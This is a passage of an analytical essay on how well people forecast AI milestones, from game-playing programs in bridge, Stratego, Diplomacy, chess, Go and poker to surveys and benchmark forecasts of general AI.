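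### Bidding as a private language

The Lille contest gave every competitor the bidding in advance, so it did not test GIB's weakest skill. In a real game, partners use bids to describe their hands to each other, and each bid means whatever they have agreed. Some partnerships have hundreds of pages of notes on these agreements, according to *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020). Players must explain their agreements to opponents who ask, so a program has to understand other people's systems as well as its own.

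GIB relied on a database of about 3,000 bidding rules. For a close decision, it used the rules to predict how the other players would respond to each possible bid, then simulated the play that followed. Any gap in the database could cause serious bidding errors. For example, if the rules contained a foolish response to a bid of seven diamonds, a program that simply looked up its bids would seldom be affected, because the bid is rare. But GIB would bid seven diamonds often, because its simulations would wrongly predict that its opponents would respond foolishly.

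In two bidding contests of 20 deals each, GIB scored 2 and 9 IMPs better than the average expert. Ginsberg did not conclude that GIB bid at expert level, because most of the problems happened to fall within its database. In situations outside the database, its bidding got drastically worse.

Card play was also less settled than the results at Lille suggested. A program that simulates deals with every hand face up plays as if it will always know where the missing cards are. If it has to guess which opponent holds a queen, it guesses correctly in every simulation, so it does not look for a line of play that avoids the guess. Ginsberg's later version partly corrected this by looking for one plan that worked against as many layouts as possible. But *Optimizing αμ* (2021) still names this kind of error as one reason the best bridge programs were closer to good amateurs than to professionals.

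### What NooK's win left out

In March 2022 NooK, a program from the French start-up NukkAI, outscored eight world bridge champions in Paris. Imperial College London reported that the champions played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, and ZME Science (2022) reported that NooK won 67 of the sets. A player only as good as the champions would have won about 40, so luck cannot explain the result.

But the champions and NooK never played each other. Each played the same deals against the same pair of robots, which were weaker than human experts. The event had no bidding, and no defense either, because the contestants always played for the side trying to take the agreed number of tricks. Noam Brown, who had helped create Pluribus, wrote in a Twitter post printed by Fortune that bridge "remains an unsolved challenge for A.I." He also said that playing with adaptable humans is much harder than playing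 with a fixed robot.

*A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* reported in June 2024 that no program had yet been shown to beat top bridge players consistently.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Position in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zia Mahmood | About 1989 | No program would beat him | Nobody played for the prize |
| Chip Martel | 1997 | GIB the world's best by about 2003 | Not met |
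| Matthew Ginsberg | 1998 | Humans' last chance to beat a computer | Wrong about the full game |
| Alvin Levy | 1998 | Expert play perhaps a few years off | Too early |
| The Spectator Australia | 2017 | World-class play "not that far off" | Not met |

Martel predicted a wait of six years, but by 2024 the wait was at least 27 years. His ratio of predicted to actual wait is at most 0.22, slightly worse than Herbert Simon's 0.25 for chess. Ginsberg's claim looks better if he meant only card-play problems like those at Lille. His improved program later solved 11 of the 12, though a programmer's own test after the event is much easier to pass than a contest.

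### Stratego

Researchers mostly described Stratego as difficult without saying when a program would master it. The main difficulty was the amount of hidden information. A Texas hold 'em player can have 1,326 hands, while *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* puts the number of ways to arrange a Stratego army at more than 10^33. The best poker programs kept track of every hand an opponent might hold, which is impossible with that many Stratego arrangements.

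DeepMind therefore built DeepNash without search. In 2022 it ranked third among human players on Gravon, an online games site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This ranking showed that DeepNash played at an expert level, but not that it was better than the best humans.

Ataraxos, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and two other universities, did search. One of its neural networks learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from the play so far. Before each move, Ataraxos used this network to sample possible arrangements, so it never had to consider all 10^33. It then played each candidate move forward from the sampled arrangements and compared the results. A move took little more than a second with a thousand of these trial continuations, each 40 plies deep.

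Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer over three weeks in 2025, with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. Niemeijer had won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have had about a one in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games were not really independent, because Niemeijer could adjust to the program between them, but that should have helped him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the world championship.

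Ataraxos also beat three of the four top-ranked players at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. It won all four matches of 50 games.

DeepMind's *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* described a real obstacle for the search methods of 2022. A forecaster who assumed the obstacle was permanent would have been wrong within three years.

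### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private between moves, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. A program therefore has to persuade people and judge whom to trust, as well as plan its moves.

Meta's Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against 82 people in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Each round of negotiation lasted five minutes, so the games did not test whether it could sustain long, detailed bargaining.

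Cicero's place in the top tenth of an open league fulfilled any forecast that a program would reach human level in online play, but not a forecast that one would beat the best players, which is a much higher standard. The score also doesn't show how much of Cicero's success came from negotiation. Meta's researchers had built strong programs for a version of the game without messages, so good tactics may account for much of it.

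### Difficulty or neglect

A milestone can come late because the game is hard or because hardly anyone is working on it. Very few people worked on bridge programs. Seven programs entered the main event at the 1998 computer championship, a "relatively small turnout" according to Whittaker's *The 1998 World Computer Bridge Championships*. Eight entered in 2000, and Ginsberg credits most of them to one or two people each. Yves Costel's WBridge was one of the newcomers that year. Its successor won the championship six times between 2005 and 2018, and researchers were still using it as their standard opponent in 2024. Go programs were also mostly the work of one or two people until DeepMind put a large team on AlphaGo.

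Stratego was clearly difficult, because dozens of researchers had already worked on it for several years, using computing that cost millions of dollars, without surpassing the best humans. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train, about a five-hundredth as much as DeepNash. A fast simulator explains part of the saving, but Ataraxos also needed only a thirtieth as many practice games, so its learning method must have been much better. Spending more money on the methods of 2022 might not have helped.

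Researchers seem to have neglected Generals.io, an online war game in which players cannot see most of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors with a fairly standard learning method. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. A large laboratory could probably have done this years earlier had it tried.

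Bridge is harder to classify, because no team on the scale of DeepMind's appears to have attempted the whole game. Some of the difficulty certainly comes from the game itself, since a program that learns by playing with copies of itself can develop a bidding language that works perfectly between the copies but is useless with a human partner. In 2001 Ginsberg correctly identified bidding and defense as GIB's weakest areas, but he wrongly expected a larger database of rules and faster processors to overcome these weaknesses by Martel's date.

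Results in other games suggest that neglect also delayed bridge. The methods behind Ataraxos set records at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players tell their partners about cards through limited hints, and produced the strongest program for *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Bridge combines hidden cards, a partner and opposing players, and the same general approach has now handled each of these. But the *dou dizhu* program was compared only with other programs, and neither game requires a player to learn an opponent's bidding system.

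Forecasters also gave these games little attention. None of the eight game milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers concerned bridge, Stratego or Diplomacy. For a neglected game, a forecast such as "within three years of a large laboratory assigning a team to it" would be more useful than a date. Martel's forecast relied on a judgment about how hard bridge was and an assumption that GIB would keep improving, and its failure does not show which was wrong.

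## Predictions by champions and bookmakers before a match

Most experts expected Garry Kasparov to beat Deep Blue in 1997, Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo in 2016, and betting sites made Libratus a clear underdog in 2017, but all three programs won. These forecasts should have been much easier than Chip Martel's guess about how far bridge programs would improve in six years, because the programs already existed and people had seen them or their predecessors play.

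### Kasparov and the chess experts

At a press conference in January 1988, someone asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, according to Hsu and colleagues, who designed Deep Thought. Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. Kasparov had better reason to be confident about his own games, and he easily beat Deep Thought in a short match in 1989.

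Larsen won a rematch in February 1993, beating an interim version of the machine 2½–1½. Müller and Schaeffer report that he then called it "nonsense" to think that IBM could beat Kasparov in 1994, adding, "Maybe in twenty more years." He was right about 1994, but Kasparov lost in 1997, about four years after the prediction. The machine Larsen faced had 14 chess chips, and its programmers had mistakenly limited how deeply it searched complex positions. The machine that beat Kasparov had about 500 chips.

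Before Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, David Levy said that Kasparov could win 6–0. Deep Blue won the first game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. For a 6–0 result to be more likely than not, Kasparov would have needed at least an 89 percent chance of winning each game, which requires a rating advantage of at least 365 points. The actual score suggests an advantage of about 120 points. Levy had said only that Kasparov "could" win 6–0, and he soon thought more of the machine. Maclean's (1996) reported that he compared its style to that of former world champion Bobby Fischer.

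*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the 1997 rematch. Lake, a computer scientist who had worked on the checkers program Chinook, predicted that Kasparov would win 4–2. These forecasts implied that Deep Blue would do no better than in 1996, although IBM had doubled its speed and a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had worked on it full-time since the previous August.

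In an interview with Comeau in *On the scene with Deep Blue II*, Monty Newborn, who was in charge of the match officials, put the 1996 machine at 2700, added at least 60 points for the new machine's extra speed and rated Kasparov at about 2800. He did not name a winner. A gap of 40 points gives Deep Blue an expected 2.7 points out of six. If half the games are draws, it also gives the machine a 24 percent chance of winning the match, as it did, compared with 5 percent if the gap is still 120 points.

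On the eve of the match, Hartston (1997) called Kasparov the clear favorite in *Go for its plug, Garry!* but thought the trend in computer speed gave him "no more than a couple of years." Hartston also wrote that hardly any other top player believed machines could be held off for much longer. So some people who picked the wrong winner in 1997 probably misjudged when a machine would win by only a year or two.

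### Lee Sedol, Ke Jie and the Go experts

AlphaGo's October 2015 games against Fan Hui were the main evidence of its strength before it played Lee Sedol. On February 22, 2016, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He told the Associated Press that the October games showed AlphaGo was slightly weaker than he was and that it had not had enough time to improve. He said the result of a match in a year or two would be hard to guess.

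The day before the first game, Lee withdrew his 5–0 forecast. "I may lose a game if I make a human mistake," he said (Yoon, 2016, *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m.*). He lost the match 4–1.

In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, on a Go forum, Kirby recalled an interview in which Lee put his chance of winning any one game at about 80 percent. If that figure had been right and the games were independent, he would have had a 94 percent chance of winning the match and only a 0.7 percent chance of winning fewer than two games. A single match is therefore strong evidence against a forecast this confident.

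Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, had also expected Lee to win 5–0. After Lee lost the first game, Ke admitted he had underestimated AlphaGo but gave himself a 60 percent chance of beating it, according to SHINE's *AlphaGo can't beat me, says Chinese Go grandmaster Ke Jie*. He thought AlphaGo might surpass all human players in a few years, or "even a few months later."

The shorter estimate was close. By early January 2017, an updated AlphaGo had won all 60 of its unofficial online games against leading players, including Ke (Fortune, 2017). It beat Ke 3–0 in May. After the first game, Ke told reporters that AlphaGo had seemed "quite humanlike" a year earlier but had become "like a god of Go" (KQED).

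Researchers were more divided when *Nature* collected predictions in January 2016. Jonathan Schaeffer said he would bet on the human. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience, but thought it could beat the top players within a year or two. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 percent chance. David Silver of DeepMind said his team would be "very disappointed" to lose, but warned that humans had tricks AlphaGo could not train against.

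In CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, the French researchers Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud agreed with DeepMind's engineers that the October version of AlphaGo would have lost to Lee. But the engineers said the new version was much stronger, and only they could test it. Cauwet and Teytaud concluded that DeepMind's optimistic prediction "could thus prove reliable."

### The odds against Libratus

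Before Libratus played its match in January 2017, betting sites offered between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against it, according to Spice. At 4 to 1, a successful $1 bet wins $4, so a bettor breaks even if the program wins one time in five. Odds of *a* to 1 against an event correspond to a probability of 1/(*a* + 1):

- 4 to 1 against: 1/5, or 20 percent
- 5 to 1 against: 1/6, or about 17 percent

To make a profit, bookmakers offer slightly worse odds than they think are fair, so they may have thought Libratus's chances were a little lower than their odds implied. Forecasts of 20 and 17 percent have Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.69.

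One win cannot prove that the odds were unreasonable, but it is evidence for forecasts that gave the program a better chance. For example, a reader who had thought the program's chance of winning was equally likely to be 20 percent or 80 percent should, after the win, be 80 percent sure that the higher figure was right.

Libratus won by such a large margin that it was almost certainly the stronger player, but a bookmaker could not have known that in advance. Professionals had beaten its predecessor, Claudico, in 2015. Programs by Libratus's creators had won the previous two annual computer poker competitions, but only against other programs. Jason Les, one of the professionals, said "I don't know what to expect" and compared Libratus to somebody who had practiced in Antarctica for years and was only now meeting other players.

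The players soon changed their minds. After nine days, Libratus led by $459,154 in chips over 49,240 hands, or 9.3 big blinds per 100 hands, about the rate at which professionals had beaten Claudico. In *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017), Jimmy Chou said that he and his colleagues had underestimated the program. They had "high hopes" for the first couple of days, but each weakness they found was gone the next morning. Over the remaining hands, Libratus won about twice as fast, at 18.5 big blinds per 100 hands, though some of the increase may have been luck.

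### Judging a program by its last games

In all three cases, people judged the program by games that were already out of date. Deep Blue's rematch came 15 months after its first match, and Libratus played 20 months after Claudico, the program it replaced. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol only five months after it played Fan Hui, and Lee thought that was too little time for it to improve enough. This would have been a sensible view of a human professional, but a program can play itself around the clock, and its developers can change its design or give it more computing power.

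Kirby tried to estimate AlphaGo's improvement. A rating list had Fan Hui at 3053 and Lee at 3533, a gap of 480 points. Professionals said AlphaGo would be a serious opponent for Lee in about two years. Kirby reasoned that if AlphaGo gained 480 points in 24 months, it would have gained about 100 in five months, enough to put it roughly among the top 200 players.

Kirby's arithmetic was correct, but both assumptions favored Lee. The calculation started AlphaGo at Fan Hui's rating, although AlphaGo had beaten him 5–0. From that rating, AlphaGo would have had to gain 96 points a month to match Lee's, nearly five times the assumed rate. The two-year estimate came from professionals who had looked at the October games, not from measuring how fast the program was improving.

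Ke Jie made the same mistake, judging AlphaGo by its more recent games against Lee. He said it was "weaker than me," as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGO AI to take on the reigning Go world champion* (2016). Even if that was true in March 2016, DeepMind had another 14 months to improve AlphaGo before it played him.

### Pride, publicity and secrecy

Pride was at most part of the reason some champions were so confident. Lee and Ke were being asked about their own ability, but people whose own ability was not in question made similar forecasts. Schaeffer had spent much of his career building programs to beat humans, and he still predicted that Lee would win. In the forum's poll before the match, 28 people predicted a 5–0 win for Lee, and only 17 predicted an AlphaGo win by any score.

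Champions may also have exaggerated their confidence to help sell their matches. But Kasparov acted on his beliefs, to his own disadvantage. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he refused to believe Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs, and he prepared to play slowly and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes. Kasparov wrote afterward that this strategy "worked perfectly in Game 1" but never again. If he had only been exaggerating in public, he would have had every reason to prepare privately for a stronger opponent.

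Lack of access to the machines explains more of the wrong predictions. IBM prepared in secret, and outsiders knew little about the new Deep Blue beyond its new chips and Benjamin's help. When Deep Blue lost the first game, many people predicted a rout. Benjamin was disappointed because his testing had convinced him that it could play much better, and it won the next game.

Lee's forecast also improved after someone explained AlphaGo's algorithm to him. He said the program might have acquired some human intuition and that he should "get a little more nervous," Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. He still expected to win, and the explanation could not replace practice games against the current version.

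A developer's willingness to play gave outsiders only weak evidence that its program would win. A company that can test its program privately has some idea of its chances, but IBM agreed to the 1996 match that Deep Blue lost, and OpenAI entered its Dota 2 program in two matches that it lost in August 2018.

### Forecasters who did better

A forecaster could do well without inside knowledge. The question *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a site similar to Metaculus. The day before the first game, they gave AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance, for a Brier score of 0.12. Their final forecast of 98 percent is much less impressive, because the question stayed open until AlphaGo had won two games.

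Individual forecasts on Good Judgment Open varied widely. One participant with an excellent record gave AlphaGo an 8 percent chance of winning, for a Brier score of 0.85. Another user asked whether the forecaster would therefore take a bet on Lee that would be profitable on average if AlphaGo's chance was below 40 percent. The forecaster called such a bet a "no-brainer" but declined to make one, and admitted that the 8 percent was partly "playing the game," so it may not have reflected what the forecaster believed.

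Bettors on BitBet, a Bitcoin gambling site, also rated AlphaGo more highly than most Go players did. The odds were about even, and one person bet 10 bitcoins, then worth about $4,000, on the program. A forum member, CutFirstThinkLater, suspected that many of the bettors knew nothing about Go and trusted Google. If so, they were right partly because they had not studied AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui.

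CutFirstThinkLater had a better argument for an AlphaGo win. Top professionals are close in strength because they are all near the human limit, but nothing would make a program stop at that level. AlphaGo was therefore likely to be clearly weaker or clearly stronger than Lee, which made a close match unlikely. CutFirstThinkLater narrowly favored Lee but would have bet on a 5–0 win for AlphaGo, because so few people expected one.

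The best forecasts in chess came from people who knew the machine or had good reason to respect it. Before Deep Thought played the former champion Anatoly Karpov in 1990, its designer Feng-hsiung Hsu predicted that he would have to resign on the machine's behalf between moves 40 and 60. Hsu resigned on move 65. Levy had correctly predicted his 4–0 loss to Deep Thought in 1989.

On January 17, 2011, the bookmaker Bodog (2011) made IBM's Watson the odds-on favorite to beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Each man had odds of 5 to 2, which implies a 29 percent chance of winning before removing the bookmaker's margin. Watson won the match, which aired in February. But Watson had already beaten both men in a practice round in front of reporters on January 13, and the producers had recorded the match on January 14, although the result was still secret.

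| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov | January 1988 | No computer beats a grandmaster before 2000 | Deep Thought beat Larsen in November 1988 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1990 | Karpov beats Deep Thought in 40 to 60 moves | Karpov won in 65 |
| David Levy | 1996 | Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0 | Kasparov won 4–2 |
| Rob Lake | 1997 | Kasparov wins the rematch 4–2 | Deep Blue won 3½–2½ |
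| Bodog | January 2011 | Watson odds-on at *Jeopardy!* | Watson won |
| Jonathan Schaeffer | January 2016 | Lee Sedol favored | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| Hajin Lee | January 2016 | 50 percent for each side | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| Lee Sedol | February 2016 | Lee wins 5–0 or 4–1 | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| Good Judgment Open | March 8, 2016 | 65 percent for AlphaGo | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| Ke Jie | March 10, 2016 | 60 percent for Ke against AlphaGo | AlphaGo won 3–0 in May 2017 |
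| Betting sites | January 2017 | 17 to 20 percent for Libratus | Libratus won |

Forecasters sometimes overestimated the computer too. After AlphaGo won its first two games against Lee, 73 people answered the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* They gave Lee a 25 percent chance, or about 9 percent a game, and he won the fourth game. Most observers similarly overestimated KataGo in its 2026 handicap match against Shin Jin-seo.

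## What these errors imply for forecasting general AI

By general AI, people usually mean a system that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can. Nobody can score a forecast of its arrival until it arrives, so people look for guidance in AI forecasts that have already come due, many of which concern games. They have drawn four main conclusions:

- AI forecasters are always too optimistic, as Herbert Simon was about chess.
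- Experts are too cautious, as many were about Go.
- Measured trends beat hunches.
- Experts' dates carry little information.

Neither the claim about optimism nor the claim about caution holds as a general rule in the game record. Simon's predicted wait for chess was a quarter of the actual one, and Chip Martel's for bridge was at most 22 percent. Piet Hut and Rémi Coulom predicted about five times the actual wait for Go. Forecasters also did not simply become more cautious as the field matured. In 1981 Ken Thompson predicted too late a date for chess, and in 1997 Martel predicted too early a date for bridge.

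### How optimistic the early researchers were

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) used original sources to check the belief that AI researchers have always promised too much. He found real optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970, Good expected a machine far more intelligent than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years.

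Early optimism about general AI came partly from chess. Some researchers thought that solving chess would come close to solving intelligence in general, so Simon's ten-year forecast for chess suggested that general AI might soon follow. Deep Blue showed that a computer could master chess and do nothing else, so even a perfect forecast for chess would have been a poor guide to general AI.

But Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how optimistic the field was. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years." Minsky denied saying it, and the article has obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald." Muehlhauser is less convincing about Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within 20 years. Muehlhauser suggests that Simon may not have meant general AI, because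 he added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at every job.

The field's reputation for optimism rests largely on public statements by a few famous people. A 1972 survey is better evidence of what most researchers thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent later than that, so the median date was between 1992 and 2022. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that this group was not substantially more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys.

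### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is a major source of the claim that experts' dates carry little information. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for general AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the year itself if a forecaster gave a year with a 50 percent chance, and the median answer for a group of experts.

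Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how far ahead each forecaster was looking. The date given was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39 percent). The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that experts added anything.

They also tested the popular joke that people predict general AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. A more plausible explanation for the cluster is that a date about 20 years away makes the research sound relevant, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

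The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" meant an expert judgment without further reasons. Experts who gave reasons therefore counted as non-experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong made a new count:

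| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers than among people working on general AI. Perhaps people choose to work on general AI because they expect it soon.

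The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts by individuals from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: five early AI scientists, 18 futurists who knew one another from the 1990s, and 23 people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. The cluster may therefore reflect who makes public predictions more than what experts believe.

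The comparison with failed forecasts is also weak, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its predicted date had passed. A 20-year forecast made in 1990 had failed, but one made in 2000 still had eight years left. The failures were therefore either old forecasts or recent ones that predicted very early dates.

One of Armstrong and Sotala's findings still holds despite these criticisms. The experts' predicted dates were often 50 years apart, so most of those dates must be badly wrong, regardless of who counts as an expert.

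### The 2016 survey's dates for mathematics

Katja Grace's 2016 survey is a fairer test, because her team chose the respondents systematically and asked about milestones that AI has since reached. It covered language, robotics, programming and mathematics as well as games. The medians below and the judgments of which milestones AI had reached by 2023 are Alexander's.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Status |
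|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2021 | 2027 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2051 | 2027 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Unmet in 2023 |

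The median forecast in 2016 was that AI would reach the Putnam milestone in 2051. The Putnam is a contest for university students, with difficult problems whose solutions the organizers already know. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That result does not meet the Putnam milestone, but it suggests that 2051 was much too late.

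The milestone for theorems is harder to judge. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for today's top journals, and specified that the AI must also come up with the theorems. A contest medal is weak evidence about this milestone, because people set the problems and already know the answers. A single proof would not be enough either, however important, and neither would a proof that a mathematician had guided the AI to find.

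Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years was much too early, while some other expert forecasts for mathematics now look much too late.

The blog Planned Obsolescence noted in 2023 that games and robotics had progressed more slowly than respondents to the 2016 survey expected, while language and programming had progressed faster. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks and the order in which it did, so the predicted order explains 1 to 4 percent of the variation in the actual order.

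Experts can revise a bad forecast. Their median date for the Putnam math competition moved 24 years earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. For general AI, two wordings of the 2016 question gave median dates 77 years apart.

### How recent forecasts have scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions resolved so far. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four AI questions.

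| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a benchmark of contest problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' general skill did not help them with AI. On the Olympiad question, their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the experts, where 1 is the worst possible. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

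An earlier contest had produced a similar result. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for superforecasters to predict the best scores on MATH and MMLU in June 2022. They expected 13 percent on MATH, but the best system scored 50. On MMLU they expected 57 percent, and the result was 68. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been lower than theirs.

Steinhardt's forecasts for the following year were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his predicted range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that Steinhardt and the Metaculus community were the best calibrated in these contests, while the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

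Forecasts for 2025 show that people do not always underestimate AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a public survey were about right on benchmarks, underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. On one benchmark, according to the same group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, participants predicted 88 percent and the best system reached 81. But the participants were not typical experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior people who expected general AI fairly soon and were recruited largely through a newsletter and posts on X.

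In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would solve one of them or substantially help to solve one. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median probabilities were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. One expert cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

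Many of the more skeptical panelists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution in any one year is about 4 percent. But the rate comes from a period when AI could offer little help, so it is a doubtful guide to what mathematicians can do with AI.

Under its official rules, the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognizes a solution, so a proof published after the end of 2025 cannot count by the end of 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, noticed this rule and gave only a 2 percent chance by 2027 but 40 percent by 2030, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His 2027 forecast could therefore get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 even if AI had helped produce a correct proof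 before the deadline. If the institute recognizes such a proof by 2030, Mayland's 2030 forecast will score 0.36 and the experts' median 0.64.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter because it requires the AI to work independently. A proof that a mathematician helped guide would probably not count. In mid-2026, the median date from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

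### Trends and the lack of a scale

The claim that measured trends predict better than hunches has the strongest support, in games and elsewhere. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Even the median of all their forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, did not clearly beat it. However, many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suited such simple rules.

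Trends on AI benchmarks are often less steady. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reported that accuracy on MATH was rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if this continued. The best score rose from about 7 percent to 50 percent within 18 months. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 percent to 25 percent within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

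Forecasting from these scores is hard partly because they can only run from 0 to 100 percent. A score stays near zero while almost all the problems are too hard, rises quickly once they become solvable, and then levels off. Chess ratings had no nearby ceiling, so they could rise in a fairly straight line for decades. General AI has no accepted equivalent of a chess rating, and nobody knows what rating it would need on such a scale.

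The closest substitute may be METR's time horizon. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures how long software tasks take human experts and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds a given share of the time. In spring 2026 the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

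The time horizon covers only software tasks, and forecasters still have to choose which curve to extend. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, used a model of how quickly the horizon would grow. The team later found that progress was running at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central forecast, but only 0.66 times the pace on a graph they had shared, which contained an error. The forecast could therefore look accurate or much too fast, depending on which curve the measurements were compared with.

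Another approach is to estimate how much computing power general AI would need. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy started from estimates of the human brain's computing power and arrived at a median date of 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because recent language models had impressed her. Alexander had hoped that an explicit model would be less sensitive to the news.

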